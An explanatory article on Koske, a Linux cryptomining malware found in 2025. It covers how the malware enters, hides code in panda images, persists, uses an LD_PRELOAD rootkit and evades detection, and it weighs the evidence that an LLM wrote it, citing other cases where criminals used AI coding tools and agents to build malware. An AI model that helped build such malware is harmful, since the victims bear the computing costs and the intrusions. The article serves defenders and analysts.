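# Koske, the Linux cryptomining malware apparently written with AI (2025)

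## What Koske is, who found it and what is known of its operators

Koske is malware that breaks into Linux computers and uses them to mine cryptocurrency for its operators. The security company Aqua Security described it in July 2025. The operators had hidden their code behind pictures of pandas, but Aqua's larger claim was that the code had probably been written with help from a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text and code to write either on request.

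### Cryptojacking and exposed servers

Computers around the world maintain the shared ledger of a cryptocurrency such as Monero by doing long calculations, and the network pays their owners in new coins. This is called mining, and an honest miner has to buy the hardware and pay for the electricity. Cryptojacking means mining on someone else's computer without permission, so that the victim bears those costs. TechRadar's *A bizarre new Linux malware can be found hiding in cute animal* cited researchers who think attackers earn relatively little this way while their victims run up large bills for cloud computing and power. Alibaba Cloud's *Remediate cryptomining* warns customers that a miner can also slow their other applications badly and spread through an internal network. Because each machine earns so little, cryptojackers try to use many of them and avoid detection.

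Linux servers suit cryptomining because they run day and night, tend to be powerful, and in many cases face the open internet. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* (2019) describes an earlier example, SambaCry, which took over Linux servers through a flaw in file-sharing software and used them to mine Monero. Attackers seldom need to choose a target. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz studied Soco404, a mining campaign that became public alongside Koske. The Hacker News' *Cross-Platform Cryptomining Attacks* (2025) quotes their view that its operator was scanning automatically for exposed services and using any way in it could find.

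In the attack that Aqua described, the attacker got in through JupyterLab, a program that lets data scientists write and run code from a web browser. If its owner leaves it open to the internet, a stranger can run code on the machine too. Machines used for this kind of work often have graphics processors (GPUs), which mine some coins much faster than an ordinary processor.

Attackers still go after such targets. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reported on PoeLLM, malware whose victims were mostly servers running AI tools. A month later, The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) described a miner that enters through an exposed part of Ray, a system for spreading AI workloads over many machines.

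### Written by a model, or calling one

When asked for a program, an LLM writes it piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the request and the text so far. The result is typically a working script, or nearly one, with comments explaining its parts. If the script fails, the user can paste in the error message and ask for a corrected version. The user then saves the text as a file and runs it without further involvement from the model.

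That last point distinguishes AI-generated malware from AI-powered malware, which press reports often conflate. An LLM writes some or all of the code of AI-generated malware before it is deployed, whereas AI-powered malware calls an AI model while it runs. An early demonstration of AI-powered malware was BlackMamba, a proof of concept from the security firm HYAS Labs. According to the survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025), BlackMamba contacts OpenAI's service each time it starts and gets fresh code for recording the victim's keystrokes. Criminals have since used AI-powered malware in real attacks. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control, with an AI agent at its centre. The botnet attacks exposed servers running Docker, which packages programs in containers, and its operators control it through the messaging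 app Telegram.

Totals of "AI malware" mostly combine code written by an LLM with code that calls one. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, collected over 400 samples for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), including malware that merely exploited an AI company's brand. Arctic Wolf, another security company, counted more than 22,000 files that triggered its AI-focused detection rules in the year to February 2026, and that figure includes both LLM-written and LLM-calling code.

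If Aqua Security is right about Koske, it is AI-generated malware. Neither Aqua's analysis nor the later independent one on the website baco.sk reports Koske calling a model while it runs. Aqua's wording was somewhat confusing on this point. Under a heading about "AI-like" adaptation, *AI-Generated Malware in Panda Image Hides Persistent Linux Threat* describes how Koske tries other routes when a connection fails, and elsewhere how it switches to another coin when a mining pool stops responding. An ordinary script can do both with a prewritten list of fallbacks. Assaf Morag, the Aqua researcher who wrote the report, reserved the term "AI-powered malware" for something worse that he expected to come later. The news site BleepingComputer nevertheless called Koske itself AI-powered in an article that survives in a repost as Digitpatrox's *New Koske Linux malware hides in cute panda images*.

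### How Koske came to light

Aqua's research team, Nautilus, caught Koske in a honeypot, a deliberately exposed machine that researchers run to attract and record attacks. Security companies run honeypots on a large scale. Bill and Jones (2026) of Darktrace, in *AI/LLM-Generated Malware Used to Exploit React2Shell*, describe the company's worldwide network of them, which it uses to watch attackers in real time. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost any activity on it is worth examining. But it is a poor way to measure how far an attack has spread, because one capture looks much the same whether the attackers hit fifty machines or fifty thousand.

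The detail about the honeypot comes from an article in the trade publication Dark Reading, which ForgottenSeer 116559 excerpted on a security forum in *AI-Generated Linux Miner 'Koske' Beats Human Malware*. Morag's report does not mention it. The article also credits Aqua with naming the malware, which is only partly right, because Koske's operators had already used the word throughout their files. Morag calls it the malware's internal name.

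The report appeared on 24 July 2025, according to the aggregator Securitricks. Two of the image addresses Aqua published contain the date 17 July 2025, so the operators were probably still uploading panda images a week before the report.

Coverage followed within days, and nearly all of it relied on Morag's text. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated Koske Linux Malware Developed With AI Aid* stayed close to the original, as did Security Boulevard's *Koske Marks a Significant Step in AI-Created Malware* (2025) in August. Aqua had reported one Serbian internet address as the origin of the attack, but BleepingComputer reported several. Ticong (2025), in *AI Turns Panda Image Into ‘New Breed of Persistent Malware’*, wrote that Aqua had traced the command infrastructure to Serbia, which would be a stronger finding than the one Aqua published. These errors are small, but a reader who saw the story in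 several outlets could easily think it had been independently confirmed.

The analysis on baco.sk is a more useful check because its author obtained two of the panda images and examined their code directly. A later guide by Wazuh, which makes security monitoring software, shows how to detect Koske on a test machine. It relies on the same four file hashes (digital fingerprints) as the baco.sk analysis, so it adds no newly captured samples.

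### The clues to the operators

Aqua published three clues to where the operators come from. The attack on the honeypot came from a Serbian IP address. The script contained Serbian phrases. And Koske downloaded one of its mining programs from a GitHub account named "vozstanica". The account was about a year old and, as far as Morag could see, hosted only a couple of miners.

Morag translated "vozstanica" as "train station" and took it for Slovak. BleepingComputer and TechRadar repeated this, which added a second possible nationality for the operators. The baco.sk analyst, whose site has a Slovak domain, says the reading is wrong, and dictionary definitions support this. *Stanica* means "station" in both Slovak and Serbian, but *voz* is the everyday word for a train only in Serbian. In Slovak it means a cart or wagon, and a train is *vlak*. The compound is awkward even in Serbian, where a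 railway station is normally a *železnička stanica*. It could be a native speaker's casual username or, less probably, a non-speaker's word-by-word translation.

The clues conflicted when they included a Slovak account, which made them look like noise or deliberate confusion. With that corrected, all three point to a Serbian speaker. TechRadar's reporter, who lives in Sarajevo, added a weaker hint of the same sort by noting that "koske" is a colloquial or dialect word for "bones".

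None of this identifies the operators. An IP address shows only the last machine a connection came through, and attackers routinely use rented or hijacked machines in other countries. Serbian is also very close to Bosnian, Montenegrin and Croatian, and a few short phrases will often read the same in all four, though *voz* counts somewhat against Croatian, which also uses *vlak*. Neither Aqua nor the baco.sk analyst names a person or a group, and BleepingComputer reported that Aqua could make no confident attribution. Morag allowed that the attacker could be either a novice relying on an LLM or a sophisticated attacker in disguise.

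Investigators often link malware to its makers through a programmer's habits, such as how they name things, which mistakes they repeat and what language they write comments in. Morag argues that attribution is hard here because "AI-washed" code no longer shows those habits, and that an attacker could even use a model to imitate another group. This seems right as far as programming style goes, because if an LLM wrote most of a script, the style is largely the model's, and thousands of other people's scripts share it.

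The argument works less well for the Serbian phrases, which Aqua lists as a sign of "obfuscated authorship". LLMs generally answer in the language of the request, so a Serbian speaker who asks for a script in Serbian is likely to get Serbian comments and messages. The phrases would then be a clue to the author. They are still weaker evidence than they would have been in 2015, because anyone can now get fluent Serbian from a chatbot, whereas a forger once had to know the language or risk a clumsy translation. Using an LLM to write the code does not obscure the origin of the attack or the name of the GitHub account.

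Another detail makes a planted clue look less likely. A victim later posted a fragment of Koske's start-up code, in which the error messages are in Serbian or a closely related language. One means that no link is available, another that two download tools are missing. The code shows them as desktop pop-ups, which is strange for malware meant to stay hidden and useless on most servers, which have no desktop. The messages look like leftovers from someone testing the script on their own computer, though this is a guess. A forger would have had easier places to leave false evidence.

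### What nobody has published

Nobody has published a count of Koske's victims. For comparison, Markovic put PoeLLM at more than 3,400 infected servers. Aqua Security's *perfctl a stealthy malware targeting millions of linux servers* gives less precise evidence of spread in an earlier case, matching a honeypot capture to complaints in several languages on developer forums about the same infection. The Koske report contains no comparable evidence.

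The operators' earnings are also unknown. Cryptojackers usually mine through a pool, a service that combines the work of many machines and shares out the coins, and some pools let anyone look up what a given account has received. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* tracked one operator's income through public pool dashboards. *Malicious cryptocurrency miners* describes a case where this was not possible, because the malware identified itself to the pool by an email address and the researchers could not see the takings without the password. To trace Koske's income, outsiders would need to know which accounts its miners were paying into, but Aqua's list of technical indicators gives only an IP address, image links and file hashes. Koske can also mine 18 different coins, so an investigator might have to add up income from many places.

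Aqua also did not release the full attack scripts. Its report shows selected pieces and describes the rest, so other researchers have to find samples themselves, as the baco.sk analyst did.

Very little has surfaced about Koske since 2025. No security company appears to have reported a new version or a new wave of infections by early December 2026. The only later source is a personal blog post in Chinese, zhaozihanzzh's *koske 恶意软件* (2026) ("Koske malware"), dated 8 February 2026, about an infection the year before. The writer found that a device no longer accepted its administrator password. Its logs were gone, two new folders contained mining software, and when restarted it displayed a line naming Koske's mining service. The start-up code fetched a panda image with almost the same file name as one on Aqua's list, so this was very probably the same campaign.

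The post shows that Koske reached at least one real machine outside Aqua's honeypot. Its owner, zhaozihanzzh, blames a weak password and does not mention JupyterLab. If the owner is right, the operators had more than one way in, but the logs were wiped, so the explanation remains an inference. The device seems to have been a small computer that boots from a memory card, much less powerful than the GPU servers that would have been most profitable. It is unknown whether anyone was still operating Koske in 2026.

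## How Koske gets in, stays, hides and mines

### Entry through an open JupyterLab server

The infection that Aqua Security recorded came from a Serbian IP address and began on a misconfigured JupyterLab server. Aqua does not say which setting was wrong, but a disabled login would be enough. According to Jupyter's documentation, the software asks for a secret login token by default, but an owner can turn this off by leaving both the token and the password blank. The developers advise against this unless something else controls who gets in. An attacker who finds such a server does not need a software flaw, because JupyterLab has a built-in terminal and anyone who opens the page can type commands into it.

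Wazuh nevertheless suggested that the attackers had "potentially" used a known flaw, CVE-2025-30370. Aqua does not mention this flaw, which is a poor match for the attack. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-30370* (2025), the flaw is in an add-on that connects JupyterLab to the version-control system Git. An attacker has to hide a command in a project folder's name, and the command runs only if a user opens that folder in JupyterLab and then picks a particular menu item. A honeypot has no user to do this, and on an open server the attacker could use the terminal instead.

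Much of what follows, including the changes to system services and the firewall, needs administrator rights, and Aqua describes no step for gaining them. Where JupyterLab runs under an ordinary account, much of the infection should therefore fail, leaving changes to that user's own files and perhaps a working miner.

### The panda images

Once in, the attacker downloads two pictures of pandas through shortened links. Both are valid JPEG files that any viewer will open. The baco.sk analyst found that one has a shell script, a list of commands for Linux to carry out, after the end of the picture, starting at byte 58,100. The script is about 2,000 lines long and performs nearly all of Koske's functions. In the other file, the rootkit, a 74-line C program that hides the rest of the malware, starts at byte 56,228.

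The trick works because a JPEG contains a marker for the end of the picture, and viewers generally ignore anything after it. If the shell, the program that runs the commands, received the whole file, it would try to read the picture data as commands and produce mostly errors. Koske therefore requests only the end of the file from the web server, using the feature that lets a browser resume an interrupted download. *koske 恶意软件*, written by the owner of an infected device, reproduces the start-up code found on that machine. The code requests everything from byte 58,101 onwards, within a byte of the baco.sk figure, and passes it straight to the shell.

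Aqua calls the images polyglot files, meaning files that different programs can read as different things, and distinguishes this from steganography, which hides a message in the picture itself, for example through tiny changes to the colours of its pixels. The recipient of such a message needs a program to extract it. Koske's operators left the picture unchanged and added the script to the end as plain text, so anyone who opened the file in a text editor and scrolled past the picture data could read it. The disguise is better suited to fooling automatic filters and the free image-hosting sites where the operators kept the files. In a network log, the download would look like part of a JPEG from an ordinary image site.

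Hiding the script in a picture is also fragile, because many hosting sites recompress uploads, which would remove the script. The start-up code contains a fixed byte position, so the operators could not switch to a picture file of a different length without breaking that code on machines they already controlled.

Aqua says that both hidden programs execute "in memory", which means something slightly different for each. The script goes from the network connection into the shell without becoming a file, so a scanner that checks files as they are saved has nothing to check. The C program is saved as a file, but in a folder that Linux keeps in working memory instead of on the disk. Koske compiles the source code there into a program the machine can run. This requires a compiler, which many stripped-down servers lack.

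Koske still writes plenty to disk. Wazuh observed it saving mining programs as files ending in ".koske", and the entries that restart it after a reboot must be on disk to work.

### Coming back after a reboot

Koske has several persistence mechanisms, or ways of starting again after a logout, a reboot or an attempt to remove it. Aqua reported the first five in this table, and zhaozihanzzh, the owner of the infected device, found the sixth.

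| Where Koske adds itself | When it runs |
|---|---|
| The user's shell start-up file | When someone opens a terminal |
| The user's shell logout file | When someone logs out |
| The system's start-up script | At boot |
| A system service named "shellkoske" | At boot, and again whenever it stops |
| Scheduled tasks | Every 30 minutes and after a reboot |
| A desktop autostart entry | When someone logs in to a graphical desktop |

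If an administrator removes five of these but misses the sixth, the malware may well return within the hour, because the remaining one can fetch the script again.

The start-up code that zhaozihanzzh copied is an endless loop. It checks whether a link to the panda image works, then fetches and runs the script. If the first link is dead, it tries a second, and if the usual download tool is missing, it uses another. Then it waits ten seconds and starts again. When both links are dead, it displays the Serbian error message, so someone using an infected desktop computer would get a new pop-up about every ten seconds. The loop doesn't check whether another copy is already running, so each new terminal window could start one more.

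All this redundancy is on the victim's machine. Every branch of the copied loop leads to one of the same two links, so the loop would have nothing to run if the link services cancelled both.

The intruder had also added a user account called "koske" to the device. A surviving log showed that two tools had been installed: clinfo, which lists hardware available for heavy computing, and tmate, which shares a terminal session over the internet. The owner could not say what tmate was for. The operators may have wanted it so they could return and type commands by hand, but this is only a guess. Changing the administrator's password worked against them, because the failed login led the owner to investigate.

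### What the rootkit hides

Koske's C program is a userland rootkit, a program that hides files and processes from ordinary programs without changing the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux programs usually list a folder by calling a shared function named readdir, which returns one entry at a time. Linux also presents each running process as a numbered folder, so tools that list processes read folders too, and an attacker who controls readdir can hide both files and processes.

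Koske overrides readdir through LD_PRELOAD, a legitimate feature that makes Linux load a chosen library before all the others. The library contains Koske's own version of the function. When a program asks for the next directory entry, this version gets it from the real readdir and compares it with a short list of names and with a process number that Koske has saved in a file. If the entry matches, Koske's version skips it and returns the next one, so the program receives a normal-looking list without the malware. Wiz's *Linux rootkits explained* describes an earlier cryptomining group that hid its miners by overriding the same function.

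Aqua lists three strings that the rootkit looks for in names: "koske", "hideproc" and "hideproc.so". The third is redundant, because any name that contains it also contains the second. More importantly, the list misses some of Koske's files. The baco.sk analyst noticed that some remain visible, and the two mining folders on zhaozihanzzh's device had names that contain none of the three strings. Changing readdir also doesn't alter the contents of files, so anyone who opens a user's start-up file can see the lines that Koske adds to it.

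Elastic's *Hooked on Linux* describes userland rootkits as easier to detect and remove than kernel rootkits, and easily disrupted by a reboot. Koske's rootkit failed after a reboot on zhaozihanzzh's device. The instruction to load its library was on disk and survived, but the library was in working memory and was lost. Linux then printed an error message naming the missing file. The owner searched for it online and learned that the malware was Koske.

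An investigator can also get around the rootkit while it is running. Sandfly Security recommends a version of BusyBox, a collection of common Linux tools in one program, that carries its own copies of the functions it needs. It never loads the attacker's library, so it shows what the rootkit hides. Sandfly adds that LD_PRELOAD rootkits slow down the command line, although mining also slows the machine, and few people could tell which was the cause. Hiding the miner from the process list does not reduce its processor use, so an administrator may see a processor running at full load with no listed program to account for it.

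### Getting a connection

Koske needs internet access to download its miners, one of which came from the GitHub account "vozstanica". It tests the connection by trying to reach GitHub with two common download tools and then with a direct network connection. If these fail, the script makes a fixed set of repairs. It clears any proxy settings, which send programs' traffic through another machine, and deletes the local firewall's rules. It also replaces the machine's DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, with public ones run by Cloudflare and Google, then locks the DNS settings file against changes.

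Aqua overstates the case when it says these repairs let Koske communicate regardless of local restrictions. Deleting a server's own firewall rules does not affect a firewall elsewhere on the network, and a company can block outside DNS servers, as Aqua itself recommends. The repairs could even make things worse for Koske. Some administrators set a firewall to refuse all traffic except what its rules allow. On such a machine, deleting the rules would cut off the connection altogether unless the script also changed the default. Replacing the DNS servers can stop a machine from finding others on its company's internal network, the sort of fault an administrator would investigate.

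If there is still no connection, Koske downloads public lists of proxies and tests many of them at once until it finds one that works. But the lists are on GitHub, and the script reaches this step only after failing to connect to GitHub. The baco.sk analyst identified this as a logic error. The step might still work if the connection fault had cleared up in the meantime, or if the network blocked only part of GitHub. It cannot work on a network that blocks GitHub completely, which is presumably the case it was written for.

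The baco.sk analyst found that most of the script also assumes Debian or a close relative such as Ubuntu, although it contains some code for macOS. Other kinds of Linux install software with different commands, so some steps would fail there. On a Mac, the rootkit and much of the persistence would not work, because macOS has neither LD_PRELOAD nor Linux's system services.

### Choosing what to mine

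Before it starts mining, Koske checks what processor and graphics hardware the machine has. Some coins, such as Monero, use calculations that suit an ordinary processor, while others, such as Ravencoin, favour a graphics card. Koske then downloads a mining program that fits the hardware and connects it to a pool. Aqua counted 18 coins that Koske can mine, and the baco.sk analyst counted about 20 in a separate sample. The lists include Monero, Ravencoin, Zano, Nexa and Tari. Most of the miners are existing programs that anyone can download, so the script picks one, starts it with the right settings and checks that it is still running.

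If a coin or its pool stops working, Koske moves to another on its list, so the operators can keep earning if a pool company closes an account it connects with malware. Aqua does not describe Koske comparing prices or working out which coin would be most profitable.

Aqua called these fallbacks and the network repairs "AI-like", but a person or a model wrote every branch before the infection began. Koske cannot work out a solution that is missing from its code, as the proxy error shows. Whenever its earlier attempts to reach GitHub fail, the script looks for help on GitHub, which a human operator would not do.

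### Detection

The baco.sk analyst looked up Koske's files on VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. At most one engine flagged each panda image, one flagged the rootkit's source code, and four flagged the script. These very low counts suggest that static detection, which recognises malware by what its code looks like, worked poorly on Koske at that point.

They are much weaker evidence of whether a running infection would go unnoticed. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) argues that a security product also considers context, such as the reputation of the site a file comes from, and can still stop malware whose file it failed to recognise. VirusTotal notes that the engines it runs are often set up differently from the products customers buy. Two other reasons for caution are specific to Koske: the complete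 image need never reach the victim's disk, and the rootkit's source code is harmless text until a compiler turns it into a library.

VirusTotal counts also change over time. In *Maat* (2020), a study of how researchers use these counts, three more scanners called an Android app malicious when it was analysed again. *Maat* attributes such shifts to scanners revising their verdicts and to VirusTotal adding or dropping scanners. An attacker can also lower the count by editing the file. Elastic tested ten Linux rootkits, then added a single meaningless byte to each, and detections fell for all ten. Detections of Azazel, which uses LD_PRELOAD as Koske does, fell from 36 of 66 engines to 21.

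Behavioural detection, which recognises malware by what it does when it runs, should be harder to escape. Wazuh ran Koske on a test machine and published six rules that raise an alert when it:

- extracts a script or C code from a saved JPEG
- downloads a miner with the ending ".koske"
- creates its modified shell start-up file
- creates the file that holds the hidden process number
- runs certain mining programs or checks whether they are running
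- connects to a particular mining pool

Wazuh also added a scan for traces of the rootkit, which by default runs every 12 hours, and a list of known file hashes.

The rules worked in Wazuh's demonstration, but several are narrow. The first works only if Koske saves the image and then cuts the script out of it, so it would have missed the code on zhaozihanzzh's device, which sent the end of the image directly to the shell. Others depend on the word "koske" in a file name, which the operators could easily change. The mining rules list the pools for only two of the coins, and the last one matches a single IP address. Although the rules are based on behaviour, they would detect this version of Koske much more reliably than a later one.

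Elastic recommends watching for more general signs, such as a new library in a temporary folder followed by a change to the file that lists which libraries Linux loads first. Ordinary software seldom does both, and Koske's rootkit would have to do something similar even if its operators renamed it. Aqua also recommends alerts for unexpected changes to DNS settings, scheduled tasks and system services, and for sudden jumps in processor use.

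There is some evidence that this approach works on AI-linked malware more widely. Of the 405 samples in Unit 42's collection, only 12 had turned up on computers running the company's endpoint protection, and the company says its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. It is assessing its own products, though, and cannot count attacks they failed to detect. But its explanation, that AI changes how people write malware and not how the malware executes, fits Koske well, because the miner has to keep a processor busy and stay connected to a pool no matter who wrote the script.

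## The evidence that a language model wrote the code

### What Aqua and others reported

Aqua Security's case rests mainly on how Koske's shell script is written. Morag lists detailed, well-structured comments, a modular layout with separate blocks of code for separate jobs, and "defensive scripting habits", meaning checks for things that might go wrong. He also lists "neutralized syntax" without defining it. He presumably means the generic style that he says makes attribution harder.

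Aqua also cites Koske's behaviour as evidence. In Morag's view, its connection tests, repairs and fallbacks "point toward AI assistance or automation frameworks". He does not say which frameworks he means. Administrators were writing set-up scripts with retries and fallbacks long before LLMs existed, so the behaviour is weak evidence that an LLM wrote the code. Morag partly concedes this by offering automation frameworks as an alternative.

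The boldest claim appeared in Dark Reading on 25 July 2025, a day after Aqua's report. In the passage excerpted by ForgottenSeer 116559, Morag said that an AI-code detector, which estimates whether a model or a person wrote a piece of code, had rated Koske essentially 100% AI-generated. His report for Aqua does not mention a detector. Nobody appears to have published the detector's name, its error rate or the code Morag tested.

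The baco.sk analyst also concluded that AI had written the script, and considers the circular search for proxies on GitHub a typical AI mistake. The analyst did not rely on the excerpts Aqua chose to publish, but had read Aqua's report, so the conclusion was not fully independent.

The sources are also somewhat inconsistent about AI's role. Aqua calls Koske AI-generated in the title of its report but says in the text that an LLM "likely" helped. The code's style does little to show which is true, because a model that added comments and error checks to a person's working script would leave much the same signs as one that wrote the whole script.

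### Which parts of Koske the evidence covers

Almost all of this evidence comes from the shell script. It is long enough to show a consistent style, and because a script runs as plain text, Aqua captured it with its comments intact.

The rootkit provides little evidence either way about whether an LLM wrote the code, because it is short and conventional. *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* (Hernandez and Rizzo, 2025) describes another cryptomining attack that hid its miner with processhider, a well-known library that filters the results of readdir much as Koske's rootkit does. Koske's author could have adapted similar public code by hand, or an LLM could have reproduced it from its training data, and the results might look identical.

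The miners are mostly ready-made, so they don't help show whether a language model wrote Koske. Aqua treats the panda images as ordinary pictures, and even if an image generator had made them, that would not show who wrote the code. A score of 100% for "Koske" can therefore only sensibly mean 100% of the script, or of whatever part of it Morag tested.

### How much tidy code proves

In an interview with Zorz (2026), *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, explained why comments in malware raise suspicion that AI wrote it. In malicious scripts that look AI-written, she sees a comment describing each function, often in the same format and sometimes with emojis. Ordinary programmers write such comments so that colleagues can maintain the code. In her experience, malware authors do not, because their code seldom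 needs maintaining for years and explaining each step mostly helps the analyst who catches it.

Kaye adds that not all code with these features is AI-generated. She also says that, as far as she knows, she has not analysed any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. The scripts she describes look AI-written to her, but she may never learn who wrote most of them. The practice is not new. Wüest's (2025) examples include a simple script from June 2024, reported by HP Wolf Security, that had French comments throughout and delivered common malware.

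There is firmer evidence that LLMs comment their code without being asked. In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware*, Roedig, Murphy and colleagues (2026) asked Cursor, an AI coding tool, for a short shell script to pack up a folder and send it to a server. The script came with explanatory comments and readable variable names. One further request was enough to disguise both, so a lack of comments would not show that a person wrote a script. The test covered only one script from one tool, and it doesn't show how often human-written malware also has comments.

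An example with invented numbers shows how much that last figure matters. Suppose that LLMs write 20% of malicious scripts like Koske's, and that 80% of the LLM-written scripts have tidy comments. The table gives the result for 1,000 scripts under two assumptions about human authors.

| | 5% of human-written scripts have tidy comments | 20% of human-written scripts have tidy comments |
|---|---|---|
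| LLM-written, with tidy comments | 160 | 160 |
| Human-written, with tidy comments | 40 | 160 |
| Chance that a tidy script is LLM-written | 80% | 50% |

How strongly tidy comments suggest that an LLM wrote a malicious shell script depends on how often humans write such comments in these scripts. Even if LLMs behave the same way in both cases, an analyst should be fairly confident if the human rate is low and undecided if it is higher. Nobody seems to have measured that rate. Kaye's experience suggests that it is low, but it is hard to tell 5% from 20% from experience of this kind.

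Aqua lists several signs, but they don't necessarily add up. If they did, each sign would multiply the odds that an LLM wrote the script by its likelihood ratio, which is how common the sign is in LLM-written scripts divided by how common it is in human-written ones. If LLMs write 20% of the scripts, the odds before looking at the code are 1 to 4. On the less favourable assumption, comments have a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. If modularity and error checks each had a ratio of 4 too, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

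But this multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent among human-written scripts and among LLM-written ones, and they almost certainly are not. Programmers learn to comment code, divide it into functions and check for errors together, so a person who does one is much more likely to do the others. The same is true of someone who adapts a well-kept open-source script. If the human-written scripts with tidy comments were exactly the ones with modules and error checks, and the same were true of the LLM-written scripts, the two extra signs would add no evidence and the answer would stay at 50%. The correct figure is probably between 50% and the result of multiplying all three signs, but much closer to 50%.

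### What a detector score means

A detector that looks at style may well be responding to the same features that analysts notice. Hernandez and Rizzo, of the security company Sysdig, used one in a case that resembles Koske. An attacker had found an exposed copy of Open WebUI, an interface for running LLMs on one's own server, and used it to upload a Python script that installed miners. They thought the script's style was typical of LLMs and gave parts of it to what they call a "ChatGPT code detector", which estimated a chance of about 85–90% that AI had generated the code or heavily assisted in writing it. The detector's stated reasons included attention to unusual cases, a structured description and uniform formatting, all of which an analyst could have noticed by eye.

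Hernandez and Rizzo also confirmed that a person had written some of the code. They do not say how they knew, though one function's name is a racial slur, which a commercial LLM would be unlikely to choose. They then treated the detector as accurate because it had not classified the code as wholly AI-generated. This confuses the probability that AI was involved, which the detector put at 85–90%, with the share of the lines that AI wrote. It is also unclear which of the two Morag meant by "essentially 100%".

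The best recent detectors rarely flag human-written code by mistake. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, trained two versions of a small code model, one on human-written files and one on machine-written files. Their detector compares how well each version predicts each piece of the code. They set it to flag about 1% of human-written files, then ran it on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, which they treat as human-written. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. At that setting, it caught only about 48% of the files in which AI had been involved.

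Six existing detectors in the same study did far worse. They look for code that a language model can easily predict, and they caught fewer than 1% of the AI files when allowed to flag 1% of the human ones, which is no better than flagging files at random. Files that mixed human and AI code were difficult for every method. Koske could be such a mix, since its operators may have edited a model's output or asked a model to improve their own script.

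Earlier comparisons also found wide differences. In *Droid* (2025), individual detectors correctly recognised between 38% and 98% of human-written code. *AICD Bench* (2026) warns that published results tend to be optimistic, because researchers mostly test detectors on code similar to the training data. Language may also matter for Koske, which is program code with some Serbian in it. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a test of eight public detectors by Orenstrakh and colleagues, in which accuracy fell significantly on program code and on text in languages other than English.

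These differences would change the results in the invented example, where LLMs write 200 of 1,000 scripts. A detector that catches 48% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 800 would flag about 104 scripts, 92% of them LLM-written. A detector that recognises only 38% of human-written code would wrongly flag 496 scripts. Even if it also caught all 200 LLM-written ones, a flagged script would have only a 29% chance of being LLM-written. Without knowing which detector Morag used, a reader cannot tell which case is closer to his. None of these figures comes from malicious shell scripts, for which there appears to be no published false-positive rate.

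### Stronger kinds of evidence

Text that a model leaves behind is better evidence than style. In 2026 Unit 42 recovered the source code of TuxBot v3, a framework for building a botnet out of routers, cameras and similar devices. The developer had left the model's working notes in the comments. The notes include self-corrections, plans for the next step and mentions of "the user", meaning the developer giving the instructions. One reads "Wait, where is the command?" A person could write that, but would be unlikely to write so many notes like it or to call themselves "the user".

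About 60 of TuxBot's files also begin with an identical warning that the code is only for education and authorised research. Unit 42 attributes the warning to the LLM too, but this is weaker evidence because people who publish hacking tools often add similar warnings.

Leftover notes have since turned up elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Government Linux Servers Targeted With SysGoRAT and Suspected AI-Generated Scripts* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which several malicious scripts contained conversational notes explaining the code to whoever had asked for it. Unit 42, which investigated, thinks the attackers either copied the scripts from a model's answer or had an AI agent deploy them. The same attackers planted false signs that their activity was an authorised security test. Leftover text can therefore be faked too, although most criminals would seem to gain little by pretending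 to have used an LLM. Such text also does not show how much of the code the model wrote. TuxBot, for example, combines the model's code with code from older botnets and a public attack toolkit.

Development records can show how code was written. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes a sophisticated Linux malware framework whose developer accidentally exposed a server containing the source code and planning documents. These included files that TRAE, an AI coding tool, had created automatically, which preserved parts of the developer's instructions. The earliest plan, dated 27 November 2025, divided the work among three teams over 20 weeks. By 4 December the project was working and had more than 88,000 lines of code. Someone had uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal by then, so the dates do not depend only on the developer's files.

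Check Point Research found that VoidLink's code closely followed the written coding rules. Its researchers then gave the documents to a model in the same tool, and the model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink in structure and content. A disciplined human team could also follow the rules this closely, but not in a week. The researchers did not recover the full conversation between the developer and the model, which is the main gap in the evidence.

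VoidLink also shows that the style of code can hide an LLM's involvement as easily as reveal it. According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), the researchers first thought that a coordinated team had spent months on VoidLink, and changed their minds only because of the leak. The company now advises analysts to assume that AI may have been involved even when nothing in the code suggests it. In the example above, this means assuming that LLMs write a larger share of such scripts. If they wrote half, tidy comments would raise the chance that an LLM wrote a given script to 80%, even on the less favourable assumption. A claim like Aqua's is therefore easier to believe about a miner found today than about one with the same code found in July 2025.

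Recovered prompt logs are better still, because they record what the person asked for and what the model returned. Trend Micro obtained 200 session logs, covering about a month in March and April 2026, from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini through a command-line tool. The logs show the criminal using the AI agent to move a control server and run a small botnet. Trend Micro counted 59 improvements in them that the model proposed without being asked. Logs like these could establish which parts of a piece of malware came from the model and which from the person, provided that the code in them matched the code in the attack.

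### Where Koske stands, and what Aqua could publish

Koske belongs at the bottom of this scale. The evidence that a model wrote it consists of its style, a score from an unnamed detector and a mistake that one analyst considers typical of AI. Aqua reports no leftover conversation with a model, planning files or prompts.

The mistake is hard to interpret on its own, because people also write fallbacks that cannot work. Unit 42 had similar trouble with TuxBot. It traces one fault to the developer, who changed an encryption key without updating a separate tool, but later lists the same fault among the LLM's errors. Koske's mistake seems more telling because the script is long, well commented and well structured, and someone that careful might be expected to notice that its search for proxies is circular. An LLM easily produces code that reads well and fails in this way, and TuxBot has several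 examples. An LLM probably wrote a good part of Koske's script, but the published evidence does not support "essentially 100%" or any particular conclusion about the rootkit.

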